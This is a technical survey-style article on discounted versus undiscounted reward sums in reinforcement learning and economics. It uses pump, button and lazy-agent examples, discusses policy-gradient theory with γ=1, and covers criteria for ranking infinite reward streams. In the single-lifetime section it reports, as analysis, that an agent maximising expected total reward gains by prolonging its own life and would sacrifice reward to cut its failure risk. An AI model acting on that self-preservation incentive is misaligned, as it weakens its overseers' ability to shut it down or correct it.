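# Discounted and undiscounted sums of future rewards as agent objectives

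## How an agent adds up rewards over time

Reinforcement learning, decision theory and economics all study agents whose choices have effects at more than one date. For example, a robot may recharge now so that it can work later, or a household may save this year to spend next year. To compare such choices, the agent or its designer needs a rule that turns a series of good and bad results into one number. The simplest rule adds up the results with equal weight. The usual rule in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, also adds them up, but first shrinks each one by a fixed proportion for every step of delay. The choice of rule can change which action is best.

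For example, an agent could run a water pump in one-hour steps. At the start of each hour, the pump is either clear or clogged. If it is clear, the agent receives a reward of 2 for that hour, and the pump has a one-in-ten chance of being clogged at the start of the next. If it is clogged, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the pump stays clogged until the agent cleans it. Cleaning takes a whole hour, gives a reward of −5, and leaves the pump clear at the start of the next hour.

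The numbers 2, 1 and −5 are rewards, and a reward is what the agent receives at one time step. "Never clean" and "clean whenever clogged" are policies, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how long the pump has been clogged doesn't affect what happens next. Economists have long studied a similar problem, when to replace an engine, and Rawat (2026) returns to it in many chapters of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

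### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Suppose the pump runs for a single eight-hour shift, clogs after three hours, and the agent leaves it clogged. The rewards are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The return is the single number obtained by combining a stream of rewards, in this case their plain sum, 11. If the agent had cleaned the pump in the fourth hour and it had then stayed clear, the return would have been 9. The return from any one shift depends partly on chance, so an agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The expected return from a given state under a given policy is the value of that state.

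A shift is an episodic task. It breaks off at some point, as a chess game or a trip through a maze does, and the undiscounted sum is easy to write down:

G = R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

R₀ is the reward for the present step, and Rₙ is the last reward before the end. The end can come at any time, as long as it comes. The formula is valid, but its results can surprise a designer. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise has a return of 1 whether it gets out in ten steps or ten thousand, so the undiscounted sum gives it no incentive to escape quickly. Designers who want speed can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside.

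If the pump runs indefinitely, the task is a continuing one and has no final reward Rₙ. Even a neglected pump earns at least 1 an hour, so the plain sum grows without limit under both "never clean" and "clean whenever clogged", and it no longer distinguishes between them.

### The discounted sum

The standard remedy is to multiply a reward that lies k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1:

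G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

When γ = 0, the agent counts only the present reward. When γ = 1, the formula becomes the undiscounted sum, so the same notation works for both kinds of task. For values in between, the weights on later rewards shrink geometrically, fast enough to keep the total finite.

If no reward is larger in size than Rmax, the discounted return is at most Rmax × (1 + γ + γ² + …). Let S be the sum in brackets. The terms after the 1 add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). The return is therefore at most Rmax/(1 − γ). When rewards run from 0 to 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), a range that *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses as its starting point. The upper limit is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

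Geometric weights have another convenience. The return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Carried over to values, this gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The best value obtainable from a state s is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible states s′ that action could lead to. An agent that knows these values only needs to look one step ahead.

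For the pump with γ = 0.9, a clogged pump that the agent never cleans is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a clear one is worth about 15.3. Cleaning a clogged pump is worth −5 + 0.9 × 15.3, or about 8.7, which is less than 10, so the agent leaves it clogged. With γ = 0.99, the agent cleans it, because from a clogged start, never cleaning is worth 100 and cleaning whenever the pump is clogged is worth about 131.

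Cleaning lowers the agent's immediate reward by 6, because it loses 5 and forgoes the 1 it would have received. It then receives an extra 1 for each hour the pump stays clear, which is ten hours on average. Because these rewards come later, discounting reduces their expected total from 10 to about 4.7 when γ is 0.9 and to about 9.1 when γ is 0.99.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A discount factor such as 0.99 doesn't make it obvious how far ahead an agent looks, so people usually convert it into a number of steps. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight in a discounted sum, and the usual shorthand for it is 1/(1 − γ). The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Solving γᵏ = ½ for k gives a half-life of ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps.

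| γ | 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Half-life, in steps | Share of the weight in the first 1/(1 − γ) steps | Steps that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 63% | 4,603 |

The shorthand is loose, because "nearly all" of the weight is really only 63 per cent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more carefully and lets the user choose the tolerance. Its ε-effective horizon is long enough to hold all but a fraction ε of the total weight. The last column of the table gives that horizon for ε = 0.01. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) reach a similar result by bounding the rewards left out. Rewards from step τ onward can add at most γ^τ × Rmax/(1 − γ), so an agent that ignores them makes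 an error no larger than that. Below, 1/(1 − γ) is the time scale over which the weights decay, and rewards beyond it still count.

All these figures are in steps, and a step is as long as the designer makes it. If the pump's agent decided every minute instead of every hour, a γ of 0.99 per hour would have to become about 0.99983 per minute to leave its patience unchanged. (The "time horizon" that researchers use to rate AI models, the length of task a model can complete, is a different quantity altogether.)

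For example, an agent might have to choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps. With a discount factor of γ, the later reward is worth 2γ¹⁰ now, so the agent waits only if 2γ¹⁰ exceeds 1, which requires γ to exceed 2^(−1/10), about 0.933. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.70 and the agent takes the 1. With γ = 0.95, it is worth 1.20 and the agent waits. The break-even discount factor is the one whose half-life is ten steps. An agent that weights all rewards equally would wait for the 2 even if it took ten million steps.

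*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives an example with three paths out of a starting state. Its figures fit a path that gives a reward of 2 per step after two empty steps, one that gives 10 per step after five, and one that gives 11 per step after six. An agent that counts only the first five steps gets totals of 6, 0 and 0, so it takes the 2-reward path. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent takes the 10-reward path. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward takes the 11-reward path. The survey adds that an agent counting 1,000 steps would prefer the 10-reward path, but this looks like a slip. On these figures, the 11-reward path has the largest total for any horizon beyond sixteen steps. Even so, each path is the best one under some reasonable way of adding up rewards, although the environment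 stays the same.

### Where the formula came from

The discounted sum is older than reinforcement learning. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, trace it to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1937 proposed that the overall utility of a stream of consumption is a weighted sum of the utilities at each date:

V = d₀r₀ + d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the utilities expected at each date, starting from the present, and each weight dₖ depends only on the delay k. Setting dₖ = γᵏ gives geometric discounting.

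Lattimore and Hutter also list limitations of defining utility this way. A steady stream of rewards and a wildly fluctuating one count as equally good if their weighted totals are the same. The simple economic models built on the formula also assume that yesterday's consumption doesn't affect today's enjoyment, so someone who prefers pizza to Chinese food one evening must prefer it every evening. An MDP can avoid this second limitation, because the designer can include last night's dinner in the state and make the reward for pizza depend on it. The first limitation is harder to avoid, and it also applies to the undiscounted sum.

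Mathematicians studying sequential decisions adopted the formula in the middle of the twentieth century. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Bellman studied the total discounted reward in 1957. Because undiscounted totals could be infinite, Ronald Howard turned to the average reward per step in 1960, and David Blackwell used discounting to address the same difficulty in 1962. Reinforcement learning grew out of that work as a way to solve sequential decision problems approximately, and it kept the discount factor.

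Rawat notes that what reinforcement learning calls the return is close to what economists call present discounted value, but that reward and utility match less well. Economists have to infer people's utility functions from their choices, whereas the designer of an agent writes down its reward function. It is natural to treat the discount factor γ as something the designer writes down too, which makes it easy to forget why it has the value it does.

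### Three jobs for one number

Three people might each set the pump's γ to 0.99 for different reasons. The owner could invest the earnings elsewhere at about 1 per cent an hour and so cares less about later income. An engineer values every hour's water equally but reckons that the pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing for good each hour. A programmer also values every hour's water equally and expects the pump to last, but cannot get the learning algorithm to converge with a higher γ. All three are maximising the same formula, and the agent will follow the same policy for each of them. But the owner would change γ if interest rates fell, the engineer if someone bought a sturdier pump, and the programmer if a better algorithm came along.

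Kaelbling and colleagues list the same three readings of γ: an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep the sum finite. Thirty years later, in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) still group the three together, writing that discounting encodes time preferences, models unknown termination times, and reduces error and variance.

The discount factor γ describes what the owner wants. Dewanto and Gallagher convert it to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, so 0.99 means about 1 per cent and 0.9 about 11 per cent. Someone who simply prefers rewards sooner, without earning interest on them, would use the same formula. Economists call this pure time preference, which means giving a later reward less weight only because it is later, not because it is uncertain.

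For an engineer, γ models the risk that the process will end. If the process has a constant chance 1 − γ of ending at each step, whatever the agent does, then the expected undiscounted sum of rewards until it ends equals the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single constant γ may describe this risk inaccurately when the chance of ending depends on the state or the agent's actions.

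The programmer's γ is a powerful computational aid. One can solve the Bellman equation by starting from any guess at the values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. This property is called contraction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names it alongside the finite return as the mathematical advantage of discounting. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error, one needs 44 passes with γ = 0.9 and 4,603 with γ = 0.999. A lower γ also reduces the noise that distant rewards add to an agent's estimates. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of values, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a general observation that lowering γ gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even when the real objective is undiscounted.

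Discounting can make the agent optimise something its designer did not ask for. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the agent earns 1 at the end of an episode if it has met its specification and 0 otherwise. The expected undiscounted return is then the probability of success. With a discount factor γ below 1, the expected return understates that probability and favours finishing early, sometimes enough to change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy succeeds nine times in ten but needs 100 steps, while another succeeds half the time and needs only ten. With γ = 0.99, the more reliable policy scores 0.33 and the faster one 0.45. Setting γ = 1 ranks the more reliable policy first, and the return remains finite because every episode ends.

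*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) criticizes discounting more bluntly, calling it "a kind of mathematical hack" that is perhaps fine in highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets but causes large and dangerous departures from the true cost in robotics. For tasks with a goal the agent can reach, the paper adds an action that stops costs and rewards from accumulating once the agent is there. The pump has no such goal, so an owner who values every hour's water equally, and whose pump never wears out, cannot use the undiscounted sum and needs another way to express that cleaning the pump is better than leaving it clogged.

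## Why an undiscounted sum can fail over infinite time

An undiscounted sum can fail to rank two endless streams of rewards even when one is better at every step. If one pump earns 1 an hour forever and another earns 2, the second pump's lead keeps growing. But the total of an endless stream is the limit of its running totals, so both totals are +∞.

Many other comparisons end in the same tie. The better pump could lose a million in its first hour and its total would still be +∞. Even a pump that has a one-in-a-billion chance of running for ever, and otherwise earns nothing, has an infinite expected total. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, attributes the tie to the number system, which has only one positive infinite value. He proposes using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with many infinite values of different sizes, so that divergent sums can have different values.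 He also objects that the usual workarounds, including pure time preference, change how an agent ranks options even when everything is finite. For example, over a single run of 1,000 hours, the undiscounted sum is finite and is higher if the agent cleans a clogged pump, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves it clogged.

Negative rewards can also leave the sum undefined. If the rewards are +1, −1, +1, −1, …, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives 0, while grouping them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … gives 1. Because the stream has no total, an agent can't use the sum to compare it with earning nothing.

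*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions ruling out all of these cases by keeping the nth reward between −2⁻ⁿ and 2⁻ⁿ. This is drastic, because the rewards after the tenth can then change the sum by at most about 0.001. A milder approach is to add up the gains and the losses separately. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) shows, for agents that care about risk, that a policy's value exists if at least one of these totals has a finite limit under every policy and from every state. The alternating stream fails this condition because both totals are infinite.

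### The agent that never stops working

An agent can have no best policy even when every policy has a finite total. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simple example, which can be pictured as a button. The agent receives a single reward, when it first presses the button. If it first presses at step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. An agent that will live for m steps should wait until step m, its last, to press.

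As m grows, the best time to press moves later without limit. In the limit, the agent never presses and gets a total reward of 0, although it could have had any total below 1. Every sum converges, but there is no best time to press because waiting one more step always gives slightly more reward.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". Each day an agent either works, for a reward of 0, or takes a holiday, for a reward of 1. It must earn its holidays by working, and s consecutive days of work earn it s² days off.

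Long stretches of work are therefore much more productive than short ones. Ten days in a row buy 100 days off, whereas two separate stretches of five days buy only 25 each. An agent with a lifetime of m days does best to work once, at the start, and then rest until it dies. It chooses s so that the work and the holiday exactly fill its life:

s + s² = m

Solving for s gives s = √(m + ¼) − ½, and the total reward is s² = m + ½ − √(m + ¼). The table compares this plan with a schedule of two days' work followed by four days' holiday, repeated until the agent dies.

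| Lifetime m, in days | Days of work under the best plan | Total reward under the best plan | Total reward from two days on, four days off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 72 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,732 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 667,332 |

Under the best plan, an agent with a longer life spends a larger share of it on holiday. An agent with 110 days is on holiday for 91 per cent of its life, and one with 1,001,000 days for 99.9 per cent.

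On day 50, however, the agent with 110 days is on holiday, while the one with 10,100 days is still working. Since 50 + 50² = 2,550, every agent with a lifetime of 2,550 days or more works on day 50. Similarly, for any other day, the best plan is to work on that day if the lifetime is long enough. If we build a plan for an endless life from these answers, the agent works every day, puts off the reward for ever and earns nothing, which is the worst possible result. The mediocre schedule in the last column would have earned an infinite amount.

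In Hutter's definition of the limit, at each step the agent picks any action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. If the number of possible actions is finite, at least one always qualifies, so the limiting policy always exists, but it may perform badly. In the example, the agent fails even though it knows the exact rule for earning holidays. Hutter expects that AIXI, his theoretical agent that learns about an unknown environment, would discover the rule and then probably make the same mistake.

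### Why the limit goes wrong

The mistake comes from doing two operations in the wrong order. For the working agent, finding the best policy for each finite lifetime and then letting the lifetime grow gives a different answer from making the lifetime infinite and then finding the best policy. The best policy for m days earns roughly m − √m over those days. As m grows, these policies approach a limiting policy, agreeing with it on more and more of the early days. But they collect all of their reward after those days, so the limiting policy earns 0 over m days, however large m is.

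Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems*, give a condition under which no other plan's running total pulls permanently ahead of the limiting plan's. The limiting plan's loss for a given lifetime is the best achievable total minus what the plan would earn over that period. The condition is that this loss, as a share of the best total, shrinks to zero as the lifetime grows. The agent that works for ever does not meet it, because its loss is 100 per cent for every lifetime.

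Their example, a simple model of economic growth, passes the test. A society with capital k produces k^α, where α is between 0 and 1, and each period it divides its output between consumption and next period's capital. Its reward is the logarithm of its consumption. Under their formula, with no discounting and α = 0.3, the society saves nothing in the last period, 23 per cent of output in the period before that, 28 per cent in the one before that, and closer to 30 per cent the further away the end is. A society with 50 periods left saves practically the same share today as one with 5,000 left. In the limit, the society always saves 30 per cent, which is a sensible plan. Cai and Nitta had already reached the same kind of result for undiscounted problems in *Treating the Future Equally*.

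In the pump example, too, the best first action stays the same once the run is long enough. With nine hours or fewer left, including the present one, an agent that weights all rewards equally leaves a clogged pump alone, because it wouldn't have time to make up the reward it loses by cleaning. With ten hours or more, it cleans. The infinite total still can't rank the two policies, but the finite totals favor cleaning for every run of ten hours or more, so extending the run indefinitely doesn't change the first action.

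These cases differ in how much an early choice depends on a very distant end date. Hutter suspected that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in environments where this dependence is weak enough, but he had no proof. He was also unsure whether the choice of horizon would be a marginal or a central issue for AI planning.

Hutter points out that replacing the lifetime with a discount factor and raising it towards 1 leads to the same problem. In the button example, the best time to press is around step 10 when γ = 0.99 and around step 100 when γ = 0.9999. Any fixed γ gives a best time, but that time grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the agent again waits for ever in the limit.

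### Where the plain sum is sound

If the designer knows that an agent will run for exactly m steps, then adding up the m rewards with equal weight is correct, so the agent with 110 days to live should work for ten of them. But Hutter notes that people seldom know the lifetime in advance, because how long they are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it does.

The plain sum also suits episodic tasks, which are certain to end even if nobody knows when. The standard model for them is the stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP with a terminal state where rewards stop. A policy that is certain to reach the terminal state is called proper. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) cites a goal that the agent can reach with certainty as a case in which total reward stays bounded. A discounted problem is also a stochastic shortest path problem if 1 − γ is read as the chance of ending at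 each step, and *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) points out that every policy is then proper. The undiscounted version is still in use. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) sets γ = 1 and states conditions under which some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step.

If an agent can avoid ending its task, whether it has a reason to finish can depend on the sign of the rewards. If an agent in a maze receives −1 for every step, wandering forever gives it a total of −∞, so any policy that gets it out in a finite average time is better. If it received +1 for every step instead, staying inside forever would give it a total of +∞, and it would have no reason to look for the exit.

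Strictly, the expected length of the task has to be finite, which is a slightly stronger requirement than being certain to end. For example, a machine could earn 1 an hour and, if still working, fail with probability 1/2 in its first hour, 1/3 in its second, 1/4 in its third and so on. Its chance of surviving n hours is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero, so it is certain to fail eventually. But its expected life is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … hours, which is infinite, and so is its expected reward. This can't happen in an MDP with finitely many states under a policy that depends only on the current state, because the risk of failure would have to keep falling with age forever.

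Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, keep the undiscounted sum finite by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They wanted to define machine intelligence as a single score for how much reward an agent collects across a wide range of environments. To show why the weighting of time matters, they compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 each, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36, and the explorer only catches up at step 640. A discount factor would settle which agent is better, but they avoid it because it would put an arbitrary number into the definition of intelligence.

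Capping the total reward at 1 means that rewards have to fade or stop, since an environment can give a reward of 0.01 at most a hundred times. Legg and Hutter describe such rewards as having "the temporal preference already factored in", although the cap doesn't favour early rewards directly. A single reward of 1 counts the same at step 1 and at step one million.

They also answer the objection that the real universe need not satisfy such a limit. They reply that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the universe, so the limit belongs to whatever system does the interpreting. This seems right, but one of the simple ways they suggest to impose the limit is geometric discounting. Someone still has to decide how the rewards fade, and the condition moves that decision from the agent's objective to the design of the rewards.

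Bounding the total reward also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The button that gives a reward of (k − 1)/k when pressed at step k satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition, because its total reward is always below 1, but there is still no best time to press it. The condition does give every agent a finite score, which is enough to compare agents.

### Adding up rewards over a single lifetime

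An agent might also have a finite lifetime that nobody knows in advance and that its own actions can change. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, gives an objective for this case:

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | history up to t ]

Here T is the last step of the agent's life, and E is the expected value given everything the agent has experienced so far. The agent lives only once, so it can't practise on repeated trials. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses nearly the same objective for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite would increase u.

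The expectation covers T as well as the rewards, so the agent can increase u by living longer, as Schmidhuber notes. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 an hour and has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently at the end of each hour. Its expected total is 100. A repair that halves the risk raises the expected total to 200, so the agent would give up as much as 100 in reward to get it, even though the hourly reward stays the same. An agent that used a fixed discount factor of 0.99 to represent the risk would see no benefit in the repair.

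Under an undiscounted sum, a longer life is valuable only when it adds reward. If the agent expects a reward of −1 on every remaining step, a shorter life gives a higher expected sum.

The undiscounted sum is also safe only while the agent's expected lifetime is finite. If the machine's agent could halve the risk of failure every hour, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent to 0.25 per cent and so on, the machine would have about a 98 per cent chance of never failing. The expected total reward would then be infinite, and the agent would again have to compare infinite totals.

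### Learning without a discount factor

Developers often train language models with policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters to raise its expected return. Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that much of this training uses γ = 1, an undiscounted sum, whereas most of the theory showing that these methods converge assumes that γ is below 1.

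Part of the difficulty is in the formula for the gradient, which weights each state by how often the agent visits it. With discounting, the weight of state s is

(1 − γ) × Σ γⁱ × Prob(the agent is in s at step i)

When γ = 1, the factor in front is zero and the sum may be infinite, so the weight is undefined.

With an undiscounted sum, a tiny change in a policy can also make its value jump. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1, after which nothing more happens. If it never leaves, its total is 0. If it leaves with a probability of one in a million at each step, it is certain to leave eventually, so its total is −1. Gradient-based methods can't handle this jump because they need the value to change smoothly with the policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the same change would lower the value by only about 0.0001.

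A third difficulty is that an agent can put off a reward forever, like the agent that never takes its holiday. Suppose that at each step the agent can either wait, which gives a reward of 0, or collect a reward of 1 and finish. Collecting is worth 1. Waiting for one step and then acting optimally is also worth 1, because the delay doesn't reduce the reward. The two actions are therefore tied even for an algorithm that has learned their values perfectly, and if it always chooses to wait, it earns 0. With any γ below 1, waiting is worth only γ, so there is no tie. Lee and Ryu conclude that methods that choose actions by their estimated values, such as Q-learning, can fail here even with good estimates.

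Their analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, and requires expected total gains and expected total losses to both be finite under every policy. Under these conditions, a best policy always exists. The button example falls outside these assumptions because its reward depends on an ever-growing count of steps. The pump does too, because the totals can be finite only if every state the agent is certain to keep returning to gives zero reward on average.

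Lee and Ryu then consider only policies that give every action some positive probability, as the output layer of a typical neural network does. All such policies have the same recurrent states, which the agent is certain to return to, and the same transient states. Since recurrent states give no reward, the algorithm can ignore them. The agent visits each transient state a finite number of times on average, and Lee and Ryu use that number in place of the undefined weight. They prove that the gradient formula works with this replacement, and that the value changes smoothly as long as every action keeps a positive probability.

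From there they prove that several algorithms converge. One is the natural policy gradient, which scales each update by how much it changes the action probabilities. After k updates, its gap to the best value that policies can approach while giving every action some chance shrinks at a rate of about 1/k. With suitably growing step sizes, the bound on the gap shrinks by a constant factor at each update. This best value equals the true optimum if no reward is negative, but may fall short of it otherwise. In the example where leaving gives a reward of −1, every policy that gives each action some chance scores −1, while staying for ever scores 0.

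Lee and Ryu note that their finiteness assumption fits language-model training, where the model typically receives one reward at the end of its output. But their proofs cover policies that store a separate set of probabilities for every state, and their experiments use two small grid worlds and the example with the jump. A language model has far too many states for such a table, so it uses a neural network to generalise across them. Lee and Ryu leave extending the proofs to this kind of approximation for future work, so the theory doesn't yet guarantee that training a language model with γ = 1 will converge.

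## Ranking endless reward streams without favouring any date

Economists faced the problem of infinite totals long before reinforcement learning existed, because they wanted to plan for nations, which have no known last year. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts for ever. He called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyment, although he worked out a discounted version later in the paper. Without discounting, he needed a way to compare plans whose total enjoyment was infinite.

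### Adding up shortfalls

Ramsey's solution was to add up what is missing instead of what is there. He assumed that a society's rate of enjoyment has a ceiling that it can reach or approach, and he called this ceiling Bliss. The best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss. Ramsey used an integral, but in yearly steps the total is

(B − u₁) + (B − u₂) + (B − u₃) + …

where B is Bliss and uₙ is the enjoyment in year n.

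The same method works for a pump if cleaning permanently clears a clog, so that 2 an hour is the most the pump can sustain. Cleaning it at once gives −5, 2, 2, 2, …, which falls short of this rate by 7, all in the first hour. Waiting an hour and then cleaning gives 1, −5, 2, 2, …, with a total shortfall of 8. Never cleaning falls short by 1 every hour, so its total shortfall is infinite. All three streams add up to +∞, but their shortfalls rank them sensibly while giving every hour equal weight.

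In Ramsey's problem, saving more brings Bliss closer but leaves less to enjoy now. He credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with a short argument for how to balance the two. If a nation saves z pounds a year and then saves one pound less, it delays its whole approach to Bliss by 1/z of a year. It spends that much longer at its present level of enjoyment and that much less time at Bliss, which costs it (B − u)/z. Under the best plan, this cost equals the enjoyment from spending one more pound, so

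amount saved × enjoyment from one more pound = B − present enjoyment.

Ramsey illustrates the rule with a family that has £500 a year. On his scale, spending £200 gives an enjoyment of 3 and Bliss is 8, so the family is 5 short of Bliss. At that level, spending one more pound adds about 1/60 to enjoyment, so the family should save 5 × 60 = £300, which is the rest of its income. Ramsey admits that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

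The method works only if some plan approaches the benchmark quickly enough to keep its total shortfall finite. A plan that falls short of Bliss by 1/n in year n gets as close to Bliss as we like, but its total shortfall is infinite. Ramsey's argument that small yearly savings would eventually bring a society as close to Bliss as it wished doesn't rule out this case. The benchmark also has to suit the problem. The original pump keeps clogging, so no policy can keep its expected reward near 2, and the right benchmark is the best long-run average, about 1.36 an hour.

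### Overtaking and catching up

Two later criteria need no benchmark because they compare streams directly. Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed the overtaking criterion in 1965, and David Gale refined it in 1967, according to *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* on the HET Website, an online history of economic thought. The catching-up criterion is usually associated with Gale.

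To compare streams x and y, let D(n) be the total of x minus the total of y over the first n steps. The criteria depend on the limit inferior (lim inf) of D(n), which is the lowest level that D(n) keeps returning to or approaching in the long run.

- **Overtaking:** x is better than y if lim inf D(n) > 0. From some step on, the lead of x never drops below some fixed positive amount. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, uses this definition.
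- **Catching up:** x is at least as good as y if lim inf D(n) ≥ 0. In the long run, x is never behind by more than a vanishing amount. If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is better.

If the original pump starts clogged, "clean whenever clogged" has a lower expected total reward than "never clean" for the first fifteen hours. It is ahead from the sixteenth hour, and its lead then grows by about 0.36 an hour, so both criteria favour cleaning.

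Overtaking and catching up rank the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) differently. The difference in total reward after n steps, D(n), runs 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so its lim inf is 0. Under overtaking, neither stream is better. Under catching up, the first stream is better, because its total is never behind, while the second stream's total is behind by 1 at every odd step. Putting a single 0 in front of the first stream turns it into the second, and so makes it worse under catching up. The criterion therefore favours an earlier start, although it is meant to treat all dates equally and both streams give a reward of 1 on every other step forever.

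Catching up can fail to rank two streams when the lead keeps switching between them. For example, the running totals of (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) differ by 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, …. Each stream repeatedly falls behind by 1, so neither catches up with the other, and overtaking cannot rank them either.

Some economists use a version of catching up in which x only has to be level or ahead at every step after some date. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, gives an example of the problem with this version. The streams (1, 0, 0, …) and (½, ¼, ⅛, …) both add up to 1, but the first stream's running total is always slightly ahead, so this version ranks it higher. Lauwers describes the result as a type of impatience. The lim inf version ranks the two streams equally.

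Even where the criteria rank every pair of options, there may be no best one, as in the earlier button example.

### What equal treatment can require

To find out whether a better criterion exists, economists wrote down what they wanted from a ranking and asked which requirements are compatible. A complete ranking compares every pair of streams, and a transitive one puts x above z whenever it puts x above y and y above z. Three other requirements matter most:

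- **Pareto:** a stream with more reward at some date and less at none is better. This is the strong form. The intermediate form requires a strict improvement only if infinitely many dates gain, and the weak form only if every date gains.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the rewards of different dates changes nothing.
- **Continuity:** a ranking doesn't jump when streams change slightly. If a sequence of streams approaches a limit, with the largest difference at any date shrinking to zero, and each stream in the sequence is at least as good as y, then so is the limit. The same holds for "at most as good as y".

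Anonymity has to stop somewhere, because applying it to all rearrangements contradicts Pareto:

1. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) each contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a rearrangement of the other.
2. If rearrangement changes nothing, the two streams are equally good.
3. The latter has more reward at date 2 and the same reward everywhere else, so by Pareto it is better.

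Economists therefore usually ask only for finite anonymity, under which swapping finitely many dates leaves a stream equally good. This requirement is too weak to make (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equally good, because turning one into the other takes infinitely many swaps. Lauwers also considers fixed-step anonymity, which allows infinitely many swaps as long as they stay within blocks of equal length. It makes the two streams equally good, because swapping the dates within each successive pair turns one into the other. Fixed-step anonymity is still compatible with strong Pareto.

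### Rankings that nobody can build

The table gives the main results for complete, transitive rankings that satisfy finite anonymity.

| Result | Year | Possible rewards at each date | Other requirements | Does such a ranking exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1965 | Any number from 0 to 1 | Strong Pareto, continuity | No |
| Svensson | 1980 | Any number from 0 to 1 | Strong Pareto | Yes, given the axiom of choice |
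| Basu and Mitra | 2003 | 0 and 1 are enough | Strong Pareto, a real-valued score for every stream | No |
| Zame | 2007 | Any number from 0 to 1 | Weak Pareto | Yes, given the axiom of choice, but nobody can define one explicitly and prove that it qualifies |
| Lauwers | 2010 | 0 or 1 | Intermediate Pareto | Yes, given the axiom of choice, but it has no explicit description |

To see why continuity causes trouble, let x be a stream that starts with 0 and continues in blocks: 0, 1, then 0, ½, 1, then 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, and so on. Let y be the same stream but with a first reward of 1. Now move the 1 from the Nth block of x to the first date, shift the block's other rewards one place later, and fill the gap with the 0 from the first date. The first reward is now 1, and no reward in the block has fallen by more than 1/N.

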